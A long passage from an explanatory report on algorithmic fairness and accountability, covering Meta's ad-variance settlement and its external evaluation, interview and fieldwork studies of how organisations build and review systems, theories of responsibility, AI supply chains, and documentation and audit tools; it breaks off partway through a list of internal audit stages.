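In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a US government lawsuit over alleged discrimination in housing advertising. The company denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, Reuters (2022) reported. It also stopped offering one targeting tool for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department. A later agreement on targets put the system under court oversight until 27 June 2026, the department announced.

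The system compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each ad, *variance* is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of actual views:

variance = ½ × Σ |share of eligible audience − share of views|

If men make up 45% of an ad's eligible audience but account for 60% of its views, women make up 55% and account for 40%, so the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15, or 15%. Meta's software then raises or lowers the ad's bids for different users to reduce the variance. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of 10% or less by gender for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81%.

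Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that these terms give Meta a lot of leeway. The terms count views rather than people, so if the eligible audience were evenly split, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. The terms also give a small ad the same weight as a large one. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, which account for 78.9% of all views, and still meet the 81% target. They have no evidence that Meta does this.

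To test the system, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches the correction on. Without the correction, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the correction, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Outsiders cannot see the eligible audience, so the researchers estimated it from the average of the corrected ads, which assumes the system was working. Corrected ads will naturally be close to their own average. The firmer finding is that ads as different as those for golf and hair products reached much more similar audiences once the correction was on.

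Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but the researchers saw little effect on these. When they labelled a hair-product ad as housing, 43–44% of its views came from Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55–60%, not far from the 60–65% with no correction. This comparison used a single ad and three audiences, so it shows that the system can behave differently for job ads but doesn't establish how it treats them in general.

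The correction also reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by an average of 12.02%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, it reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared, which is the levelling down that critics of fairness metrics fear. The researchers then tried splitting the budget equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women, with a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money, so the loss came from Meta's design, not from the goal of a balanced audience.

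Complaints about job ads have continued. In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, the lawyer Berty Bannor describes a decision by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that Meta discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had earlier tested Meta's platform with ads for real vacancies that used gender-neutral wording and pictures.

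### Who could see what

The investigators in these cases had very different kinds of access:

| Investigator | Could see | Could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Galdón-Clavell, with the agency's cooperation | Five years of real decisions | The platform's rules, analysts' searches, candidates' qualifications |
| Ali and colleagues and Imana and colleagues, as ordinary advertisers | Who saw the ads they placed | The platform's predictions, rival bids, who was online |
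| Guidehouse, the reviewer under Meta's settlement | Meta's totals for each housing ad | Meta's internal data, advertisers' costs |
| Amsterdam's own staff | The model, individual applications and outcomes | How caseworkers would have judged the pilot's applications |
| Lighthouse Reports | The model, its code and results by group | Individual applications |

More access did not always bring better evidence of cause. Ali and colleagues, working as advertisers, could not look inside Facebook, but they could run two ads at the same time and change only one thing, so they could attribute the difference in audience to the platform. Galdón-Clavell had half a million entries but could not change anything, and so could measure the disparities precisely but not locate their source. However, Ali and colleagues could describe only how Facebook delivered the ads they had placed, not how it delivers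 job or housing ads in general.

An official reviewer may see less than an ordinary customer. Meta proposes the reviewer, Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Meta also pays Guidehouse and sends it totals every four months. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from these totals, but it runs no test ads and receives no price information, so it could not have discovered that advertisers were paying more to reach fewer people.

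The journalists in Amsterdam used an arrangement that could suit other public bodies. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote the tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned only the totals. The journalists had to trust the officials to run the tests honestly, but they learned things the city had not looked for, including the bias against parents.

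Without such outside scrutiny, the public depends on what an institution decides to publish. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, and does not mention the pilot's results. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the UWV, the Dutch agency for employee benefits, did not publish an internal analysis showing that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had received the analysis by December, and the public learned of it from journalists in October 2026.

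## Interviews and fieldwork inside organisations that build and buy systems

Audits can show how an organisation's decisions affected people, but they rarely reveal who made the choices behind those decisions, or why. Barcelona Activa's analysts, for example, left no record of the keywords they searched for. Researchers study how such choices are made by interviewing the people who make them or working alongside them.

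### How a business goal becomes a target variable

*Problem formulation* is the work of turning a practical aim into something a model can predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides it into three choices: what to predict, which inputs to use, and which people or cases to make predictions about. In the hospital study, changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

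Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed this choice as it happened. One of them worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews with its staff and took over 400 pages of notes. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor credit or little credit history. It sells these "leads" to car dealers. A manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them, and the meaning of "better" changed as the work went on:

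1. **Quality.** Some staff judged a lead by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed only that a good lead brings the dealer business.
2. **Approval by a particular dealer.** A good lead became one that the dealer could finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
3. **Credit score.** CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it whom they had approved. It did have approximate credit scores for about 10% of leads, so the team tried to predict scores for the rest.
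4. **A score above 500.** CarCorp's suppliers reported scores in overlapping ranges, such as 476–525 and 451–500, which were hard to combine. Market research suggested that people above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team reduced the task to predicting which side of 500 a person was on.

The last version also failed. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which includes the threshold, and the models could separate those above it from those below only slightly better than chance. Free tax data did not help, and the team could not tell whether commercial credit data would be worth the price without buying it. The company halted the project two months later.

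Each change solved a practical problem, and Passi and Barocas found that staff rarely discussed such choices in ethical terms. But the changes mattered to people looking for loans. The second version might have sent someone with a score of 480 to the one dealer willing to lend to them, while the fourth would have marked the same person as a poor lead for every dealer.

Sometimes a critic could object to a system's aim before anyone writes code. Passi and Barocas describe universities that use prediction to decide which discounts will attract which applicants. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four $5,000 discounts for richer ones. If each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, the university takes in $240,000 over four years. At CarCorp the aim was ordinary, and the choices that deserved scrutiny came later, in meetings about missing data.

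Passi and Barocas chose this project because the changes were especially visible in it, although they saw similar ones elsewhere in the company. CarCorp's model never went into use, so there was no disparity to measure. Luke Guerdan and colleagues found the same practice in a 2025 study. The 15 data scientists they interviewed, who worked in education and healthcare, often swapped one target for another if the first proved too hard to predict.

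### Data work and the people who do it

CarCorp lacked the data it needed because dealers had little reason to supply them. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues reported many such problems in 2021, after interviewing 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on AI for high-stakes uses such as healthcare. They used the term *data cascade* for a neglected fault in the data that causes further problems later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and almost half had experienced two or more in a single project.

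Some cascades began when developers trained a model on clean data and then used it where dust or poor lighting spoiled the images. Others began because developers did not know the subject well, nobody had documented the data, or frontline workers had to collect data on top of their normal jobs. A fault could take two or three years to surface. Practitioners knew data mattered, but building models brought more prestige and reward. The 92% figure comes from people on difficult projects, often in places with few existing digital records, so it is not an estimate for the whole industry.

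Annotators have even less control over the data. Milagros Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two annotation companies, in Argentina and Bulgaria, for a study published in 2020. They found that the categories came from clients, and that annotators and their managers mostly treated them as given. This differs from the explanation researchers often give, that biased labels come from annotators' prejudices.

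In 2022 Miceli and Julian Posada examined 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients connected with three online platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. Workers were reluctant to question instructions because their work was insecure and they depended on the income. Labelling software and performance targets also left them little room to depart from the client's view.

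These findings suggest that hiring more varied annotators may not be enough. In the experiment on offensive tweets, people labelled tweets differently when a note mentioned the writer's dialect. An annotator who speaks the dialect does not need the note, but cannot use that knowledge if the client's form offers only "offensive" and "not offensive" and a supervisor counts disagreement as error. Neither of Miceli's studies measured how the labels would have differed under other instructions, so they identify a source of bias but not its size.

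### Noticing a problem without being able to fix it

In a 2019 study, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies and surveyed another 267. About half of those surveyed said their team had found a fairness problem in one of its products. Teams often learned of problems from customer complaints or the press, because they had not known which groups to test or had no demographic data. Many teams wanted help collecting better data, while researchers were offering them ways to adjust models.

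Teams can look for problems earlier through *disaggregated evaluation*, which measures a system's performance separately for each group. Michael Madaio and colleagues studied how 33 practitioners, in ten teams at three technology companies, planned such tests. The practitioners had trouble choosing groups and metrics and finding suitable data, and they seldom consulted the people a system would affect. Business priorities also led them to focus on important customers over marginalised groups, so their tests could miss the groups most at risk.

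People who find a fairness problem may lack the time or authority to fix it. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for a 2021 study and found that companies often acted only under outside pressure. Volunteers did much of the work and were not rewarded for it in performance reviews. Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people with formal ethics roles for a 2023 study and found that product launches took priority, that ethical gains were hard to express in the metrics companies used to judge success, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these employees relied on. The employees had no authority to stop a launch, so they had to persuade colleagues, and they took a personal risk each time they objected. The risk was greater for those from marginalised backgrounds.

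Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, found much the same at companies that had since set up dedicated fairness teams. They interviewed 11 engineers and researchers at seven companies, each with over a billion customers. The interviewees build *recommender systems*, which decide which posts, products or advertisements each user sees. All 11 spent 10% or less of their working time on fairness, compared with more than half on building and testing models. The fairness team usually became involved only after a system had gone live, and sometimes commented on a design that the engineers had already replaced. Most of the engineers could decide whether to act on its advice.

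One of them said the team would normally remove a single input if asked, but anything laborious needed a wider discussion. This makes the easiest changes the most likely, though they may not be the most useful. In the experiment with 61,440 models, removing race from the inputs affected measured fairness far less than the choice of cut-off did.

The engineers got on much better with their companies' lawyers, who were involved from the start and gave clear answers. This suggests that timing and authority matter at least as much as engineers' attitudes, although Yan and colleagues did not interview any lawyers or fairness staff. It is also easier to write clear rules about which data a team may use than about whether the results are fair. In a typical project, the engineers wrote more than five new fairness metrics, and about half had trouble reusing older ones because nobody had documented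 them properly. With new metrics for each system, a company would struggle to tell whether its products were becoming fairer.

Madaio and colleagues explored one possible remedy in 2020 by designing a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. Fairness work at these companies mostly depended on individuals who chose to champion it. The practitioners thought a checklist could give such people a formal occasion to raise concerns, but they also feared that colleagues would tick the boxes without thinking. A checklist can prompt people to ask a question before launch, but someone still needs the power to delay the launch if the answer is bad.

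### Modular development

Engineers may also believe that a problem is someone else's responsibility. For a 2023 study of how people divide up this responsibility, David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many felt that the questions in ethics guidelines were not theirs to answer. Developers assemble most software from *modules*, components that other people wrote and that a developer can use without knowing how they work. People who built general-purpose modules said they could not know how others would use them, and people who used those modules could not see how they had been made.

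Suppose the retail chain's vendor buys a module that extracts qualifications from résumés. The module, whose author never sees an applicant, does not recognise most foreign degrees and leaves the field blank. The vendor's engineer follows normal practice and treats a blank as "no qualification". The chain, which never sees the blank field, sets a threshold that nobody without a qualification can reach. Immigrants with good degrees are then screened out, although all three parties have done their jobs competently.

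This pattern is hard to break because each excuse is partly true. Modules are useful because they let people ignore one another's work, and no engineer can investigate every component and every customer. But the module's author could publish a list of the countries whose degrees it recognises, and the vendor could count the blanks by country. Widder and Nafus recommend starting with such limited obligations between people who directly supply or use each other's work, and they criticise guidelines that assume one engineer can see and control the whole system. Their interviews show where engineers think their responsibility ends, but a court or an ethicist may set the limit elsewhere.

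Ruster's research review *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) lists four common barriers to responsible AI: modularity, organisational culture, a lack of power to act, and the belief that technology is neutral.

### Lenders who think they are already fair

Many companies that lend through smartphone apps in low- and middle-income countries believe their systems are neutral. They use data from applicants' phones to assess people who have no credit history. Between August 2023 and February 2024, 25 people who run, fund, work for or do research with these companies gave interviews about fairness. All but one of the companies insisted that they were fair. Many interviewees reasoned that a model that does not know an applicant's gender cannot discriminate. Others said that the service was fair because anyone with a phone could apply, or because any loan to someone whom banks ignore does good. The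 first argument is the weakest, since the hospital program produced racially biased results without using race.

One chief executive argued more convincingly that women in his markets have less money than men on average, so lower scores for them may be accurate, and that a loan someone cannot repay leaves that person worse off. His argument resembles Corbett-Davies and Goel's case for estimating risk as accurately as possible, and has the same weakness, because someone has to decide what the score should predict. A lender could train its model to predict default, late payment or profit, and a woman who always repays a week late would score badly on late payment and perhaps very well on profit.

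Only one interviewee described using a fairness metric. Her company aimed for equal *loss ratios*, which compare losses on bad loans with income from lending, and adjusted interest rates so that no group was unusually profitable for its level of risk. This protects borrowers from overcharging but does nothing for people the company turns away. A lender could approve 60% of men and 30% of women and still have the same loss ratio for both. Her company was also the only one in the interviews with an ethics committee.

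Financial pressure partly explains the neglect. Many of these lenders are start-ups that lose money, and interviewees said investors' growth targets left few resources for fairness checks or for reaching people who are harder to assess.

### Two attempts to change the process

Two studies from 2026 tried to make organisations examine their choices deliberately. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, borrowed a method from safety engineering, in which analysts go through a system before an accident and look for what could go wrong. Their version has four steps:

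1. Map the whole process, including the people, rules and software.
2. Mark every point at which someone could receive unfair treatment.
3. Rate how serious and how likely each hazard is, and trace which later decision it would affect first.
4. Propose a change to the process for each hazard.

The analysts applied a hazard analysis to recruitment at a machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a new school within a Swiss university. Three human-resources staff, one at the manufacturer and two at the school, described how hiring worked and later commented on the results. The analysts listed 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, and only four of the 29 involved AI. At the manufacturer, managers could appoint an internal candidate without comparing that person with anyone else. The school hired some student assistants without advertising the jobs. One of the AI hazards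 was new: applicants who practise with the same language model the school uses to write interview questions may have an advantage.

The two analysts first worked separately and produced considerably different lists. At the manufacturer, one found nine hazards and the other 13, with seven in common. At the school, they found nine and 11, with six in common. If every hazard were equally easy to spot, these overlaps would imply about 17 hazards in each process, two or three more than the analysts together listed. Some hazards are surely harder to spot than others, so the real number is probably higher.

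The staff's comments exposed other errors. The analysts had concluded that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that recruiters followed the procedure, but one manager said she did this for professorships. The school's staff also pointed out that the analysts had missed a risk in informal cases, which never enter the official process. The manufacturer's representative agreed that the layout of a CV could sway reviewers but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. Broccia and colleagues did not put any of their proposals into practice, so the study shows that the method can uncover plausible risks but does not show whether it makes hiring fairer.

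In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a US non-profit through which members of the public lend small sums to borrowers around the world. Nine employees from five departments took part in workshops on how Kiva should recommend borrowers to lenders. The researchers sorted the employees' concerns using *organisational justice*, a theory from workplace research that covers fair outcomes, fair procedures and respectful treatment.

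Most fairness metrics cover only outcomes. Kiva's employees also worried about photographs, because lenders may prefer a borrower with a clear, smiling portrait. They disagreed about how far Kiva should promote neglected loans, which one compared to "playing God", and how far it should leave the choice to lenders. The study proposes indicators for all three kinds of justice, including the emotion in a photograph, the share of lenders who rely on recommendations, and how fair people think the results are.

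When the employees chose the most important indicators of fairness, one of the most popular was lender conversion, the number of lenders who become recurrent users. Some argued, reasonably, that returning lenders provide more money for borrowers. But conversion is also an ordinary measure of commercial success, and it can rise while the same borrowers remain without funding. No borrowers or lenders took part in the workshops, partly because of privacy and language, so borrowers could not raise this objection themselves. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues plan to build a dashboard of these indicators, which would make it possible to see whether the indicators change any decisions.

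### What interviews and fieldwork can establish

These studies explain well how something happens but are poor evidence of how often it happens. All 11 engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. Even if almost a quarter of all such engineers spent more than that, a random sample of 11 would include none of them about one time in 20. The engineers were volunteers rather than a random sample, and volunteers for a study of fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do. In this case that makes the finding more convincing, because less interested engineers are unlikely to spend more time on fairness.

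Selection may work in the opposite direction in other studies. Only 25 of the more than 160 people invited to the interviews about smartphone lending took part. Companies with something to hide have good reason to refuse, and employees who do talk may protect their employer or exaggerate their own efforts. Some of the engineers in the recommender study worried about revealing confidential information, and the researchers let them choose written notes instead of a recording. Broccia and colleagues picked their two organisations because they could get access to them.

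Watching people work avoids some of these problems. When a CarCorp analyst later explained why the project had failed, he described how hard it was to separate people with different kinds of bad credit, as if that had always been the task. A researcher who had only interviewed him afterwards might never have learned that the company began by trying to match people with dealers. But fieldwork takes months, covers very few organisations and usually depends on promises of anonymity, which prevent others from checking the account.

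Interview studies from 2019 onwards have repeatedly found the same lack of time, poor incentives and late involvement of fairness staff. This agreement gives some reassurance, although many of the studies recruited from a small group of large technology companies. The most recent studies are also less current than their dates suggest, since Yan and colleagues carried out their interviews in 2022. Surveys cover more organisations in less depth. Ruster cites a review of the largest US companies in 1994, which found that most had adopted ethics codes but varied widely in how far they put them into practice. Ruster also cites a 2024 study of large global firms, which found that few had put responsible AI into practice extensively.

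The most serious gap in this research is between what researchers see inside organisations and what happens to people outside. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how using cost as a label affected Black patients, but they did not observe the meetings in which the developer chose it. Passi and Barocas sat in on such meetings at CarCorp, but no borrower ever received a decision from the model. Amsterdam's welfare experiment comes closest to covering both, because the city recorded its reasons for choosing a fairness metric and the results of its pilot, and let journalists examine them.

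## How responsibility is assigned to developers and organisations

Knowing who chose a label would not settle who should be held responsible for its effects. The developer of the hospital program trained it to predict spending, and hospitals acted on the scores, but neither controlled all the reasons why spending on Black patients was lower. Either could accept that the label produced the disparity and still deny that it was to blame, owed compensation or had to explain its actions.

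### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

*Causal responsibility* means only that someone's conduct contributed to an outcome. *Moral blame* requires more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts share: the person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. *Legal liability* is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, which a court can enforce. *Accountability*, as before, is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences.

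The retail chain's hiring shows how causation, blame, liability and accountability differ. The vendor's engineer who treats a blank field as "no qualification" helps cause the rejection of immigrants with good degrees, but is hardly to blame if nobody told the engineer that the software misses foreign degrees. The chain may be liable for a label the vendor chose. Its head of recruitment may have to explain the rejections to the directors even if everyone acted reasonably.

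What people can be expected to know also changes over time. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself, and was surprised by how fast it spread. Few would accept that surprise as an excuse now. Similarly, a developer who used cost as a stand-in for illness before 2019 could plead ignorance more convincingly than one who does so today.

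In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias warned of a "responsibility gap", arguing that the less people can control what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This argument is weaker for group disparities than for individual mistakes, because no developer can foresee which applicant a model will misjudge, but anyone with the scores and the applicants' groups can calculate each group's selection rate before launch.

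### Bovens's model

The usual definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made England's property holders give a count of what they owned. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead.

In Bovens's model, an *actor* must explain and justify its conduct to a *forum*, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Another body can impose these consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves parliament to act on it. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

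This definition excludes transparency and participation, which are often called accountability. Transparency means publishing information, which helps a forum but does not create one. People are consulted before a decision in participation, whereas accountability comes afterwards. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check is an example of transparency. The city's Participation Council persuaded officials to drop several features, but it could not make them end the project when it objected. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements comes closer to accountability, because it set targets, appointed a reviewer and put the company under court supervision.

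Wieringa's *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020) uses the model to organise 93 core articles from a review of 242. The actor may be a developer, a user or someone who decides what a system should do. A forum can hold an individual, a manager or a whole organisation to account. It may be political, legal, administrative, professional or social, and each kind needs a different explanation. A court might ask the retail chain whether its screen is related to the job, while another data scientist might ask how the vendor tested it.

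Wieringa distinguishes harm caused by a system that fails from harm caused by one that works correctly. The hospital program predicted spending well, so an investigator looking only for a malfunction would have cleared it. Some writers Wieringa reviews also argue that developers bear more responsibility when they leave users fewer choices. Whoever set the chain's threshold at 0.6 should have to defend it, whether the vendor fixed it and hid the setting or the chain chose it.

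Bovens's definition leaves open who should fill each role. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, use moral philosophy to narrow the choice. People whose faulty conduct contributed to a harm are candidates for the role of actor, and people who suffered it, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Many of the arrangements described so far give neither the people harmed nor their representatives such a place. Kiva's fairness workshops, for instance, included no borrowers.

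### Four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, who helped classify bias in computer systems, described four barriers to accountability in a 1996 essay. She revised them with Cooper and other researchers in 2022.

The problem of *many hands* arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody can tell who is to blame. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak investigation of earlier accidents. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that such cases are difficult because the programmer may be at fault, but the user's action is usually the immediate cause. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning involves even more people, because developers build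 on models that others have already trained.

Under a common legal test, a party causes a harm if the harm would not have happened *but for* that party's conduct. Each stage of the chain's three-stage process had an impact ratio of 0.9, but the whole process had a ratio of 0.729, which fails the four-fifths test. If any one stage closed its gap, the overall ratio would rise to 0.81 and pass. Each of the three parties therefore caused the failure under the legal test, although each can show that its own stage passes.

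Now suppose each stage has a ratio of 0.85. The overall ratio falls to 0.61, and closing the gap at any one stage raises it only to 0.72. By the but-for test, no single party caused the process to fail, although the disparity is worse than before. An investigator can avoid this absurd result by asking how much each stage added to the gap instead of whether it was decisive.

The second barrier is the habit of treating *bugs* as inevitable. Cooper and colleagues think this excuse has become more plausible because every statistical model makes some errors. Their example is a skin-cancer detector that is 94% accurate, whose makers can dismiss any missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. But suppose the detector is wrong for 4% of 9,000 lighter-skinned patients and 24% of 1,000 darker-skinned patients. It would make 600 errors in 10,000 patients, which is still 6%. Some errors may be unavoidable,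 but the developers should still explain why they are six times as common among darker-skinned patients.

People are tempted to *blame the computer* because it is often the nearest cause of the harm and does work that a responsible person used to do. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues object even to the phrase "accountable algorithms", because it assigns a moral duty to something that cannot have one. They also accuse Northpointe of shifting the blame when it answered ProPublica by pointing to the conflict between definitions of fairness. That criticism is only partly fair. The conflict is a mathematical fact, which excuses Northpointe for failing to meet both definitions, but the company still had to justify the one it preferred.

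The fourth barrier, *ownership without liability*, arises when companies claim strong property rights over software but disclaim responsibility in their contracts for what it does. Vendors now also cite trade secrets when they refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal (2026; first published in a law review in 2019) criticises US courts for denying defendants the source code of programs that produced evidence against them.

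Cooper and colleagues do not regard the barriers as permanent. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory results as faults to correct rather than dismissing them as unavoidable. This is a reasonable description of researchers, but the interviews with product teams suggest that companies have been slower to change.

### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also shift blame from a machine to the person operating it, whose position the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a *moral crumple zone* in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator of a highly automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Accounts of the crash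 often stressed the pilots' errors, although years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

Cooper and colleagues describe the same tactic as "the human user as scapegoat" and apply it to Tesla, whose drivers have taken the blame for accidents involving Autopilot. Hiring software can put recruiters in a similar position. Suppose the retail chain gives a recruiter four hours to review its 230 rejections, just over a minute for each. The recruiter can reverse a rejection but doesn't have time to find out whether it was wrong. If an applicant complains, the vendor can still reply that a human made the final decision.

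Some people in this position should not be excused. In an earlier example, a recruiter reinstated 18 people from group A and two from group B, which created a disparity that the software had not produced. The three conditions for moral blame help to distinguish the cases. This recruiter controlled which names to reinstate and could have noticed the pattern.

### Supply chains and general-purpose models

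Most writing on accountability assumes that one organisation builds or runs the system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this assumption is increasingly unrealistic because companies rent components from one another over the internet. For example, one firm sold universities exam-monitoring software built on Amazon's facial recognition. If the software fails to recognise a student, the student may complain to the university or the firm, but neither built the facial recognition model. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, points out that systems built in-house often rely on complex supply chains too.

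Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see its *accountability horizon*. A company knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little beyond that. A model's provider may not know what customers use it for, and those customers do not know how it was trained. A reliable risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases no party can carry one out.

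*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why suppliers fail to pass warnings along the supply chain. They may keep what they know confidential, they may be unaware of a risk they have created, or the risk may appear only when someone combines their products. For example, the module that missed foreign degrees did little harm until the vendor and the chain built on it.

The problem is greatest for general-purpose models. A company that develops a large language model cannot test it on the chain's vacancies, because it may not know the chain exists. But it can run general tests with paired applications, tell customers the results, and warn them before it replaces the model, since the hiring experiments showed that an audit of the old model may not apply to the new one.

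Providers also keep more control over their products than they once did. In the 1990s a software company sold a disk and had little control over it afterwards. A company that runs its model on its own servers can change, restrict or withdraw it at any time. This continuing control is a good reason to agree with Chen and Metcalf, who reject the idea that a developer's responsibility ends at deployment. Providers' ignorance about their customers may also be partly a choice. Cobbe and colleagues note that providers bill customers for each request but do little to check who those customers are or what they intend.

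Legal roles do not always match this division of control. Under EU data-protection law, the customer of an AI service is usually the *controller*, which carries the main duties, and the provider is often a *processor*, which supposedly follows the customer's instructions. But the customer may be a small firm that had to accept the provider's standard contract. The EU's highest court looks at who actually has influence, whatever the contract says, but only when someone brings a case.

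Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft of the EU's AI Act because it could have made customers responsible for training and testing rules they had no means of following, if they used a general service for a purpose its provider had not intended. They feared that such customers would pretend to comply. The final Act partly addresses this objection by giving developers of general-purpose models duties of their own.

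Providers could learn more by checking customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but this would reveal only the next one or two steps in the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which. This makes it hard to say how often an employer is too far down the chain for a developer to know about it.

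### Responsibility for each hiring decision

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. This approach works better for individual decisions than for a whole system. The table applies it to the retail chain, using invented details that follow the earlier examples.

| Decision | Who made it | Who could foresee the disparity | Who could change it | What record exists | Who can demand an answer |
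|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: a high rating after a year | Vendor | The chain, which knows its managers; the vendor, if it asks | Vendor | The vendor's design notes | The chain, if its contract allows |
| Data: records of past employees only | The chain supplied them and the vendor accepted them | Both | The chain, by hiring a few low scorers at random | Personnel files, with no notes on how managers rate staff | The chain and the vendor, from each other |
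| Threshold: 0.6 | The chain's head of recruitment | The vendor, from test data; the chain, after one round of hiring | The chain | The setting, but no reason for it | The chain's directors |
| Configuration: a blank counts as "no qualification" | The vendor's engineer; the chain kept the default | The vendor, by counting blanks by country | Either | A line of code | The chain, if it knows about the setting |
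| Human review: a recruiter may reinstate people | The chain | The chain, by comparing groups | The chain | Names, but no reasons | The recruiter's manager |
| Appeal: none | The chain, by omission | The chain | The chain | None | Nobody |

Responsibility for the threshold is the easiest to assign, because the chain chose it, could measure its effect and could change it in minutes. Responsibility for the target is harder to assign, because the vendor controls the label but the chain is more likely to know that some managers underrate people in group B. Ignorance does not fully excuse either party, since the vendor could have asked how managers give ratings and the chain could have asked what the model predicts. A contract could require both to ask these questions.

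Rejected applicants do not appear in the last column. A court or regulator might question either company about any of these decisions, but usually only after someone complains. Applicants rarely know enough to complain, and they may not know that the vendor exists. This is partly why *Mobley v. Workday* is unusual. In that case, a rejected applicant sued a software vendor instead of the employers that used its product.

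### Records

The simplest instruments add to the table's "record" column. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets*, documents that accompany a dataset and explain why it was created, whom it covers, how it was collected and labelled, and which uses to avoid. A datasheet for the chain's personnel records should state that the label depends on managers' ratings and that the records contain no outcomes for rejected applicants. But its author can disclose only what they know, and an honest employee could write "rated by managers" without suspecting that the ratings are biased.

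*Model cards*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describe a finished model's intended uses, how its developers tested it, and how well it performs for different groups. One weakness is that developers choose the groups. A vendor that merges two minorities to hide a gap, as in the example of fairness hacking, could report the smaller figure without making a false statement. The vendor's card also cannot describe the effects of a threshold that the chain has not yet set.

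Cobbe and colleagues point out that such documents cover single points in a system's life, not the connections between organisations. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a broader proposal, *reviewability*, in which an organisation keeps relevant records throughout the process, starting with the problem it wants to solve and the likely effects on people. These records could have shown whether Barcelona Activa's analysts filtered candidates by sex, though keeping them would have taken the analysts time on every search.

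### Audits and impact assessments

An *internal audit* allows a company to examine its own system before launch. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure in 2020, drawing on industries such as aerospace and medical devices. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors establish what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply.
2. **Mapping.** They identify the people involved and find out who made which choices.
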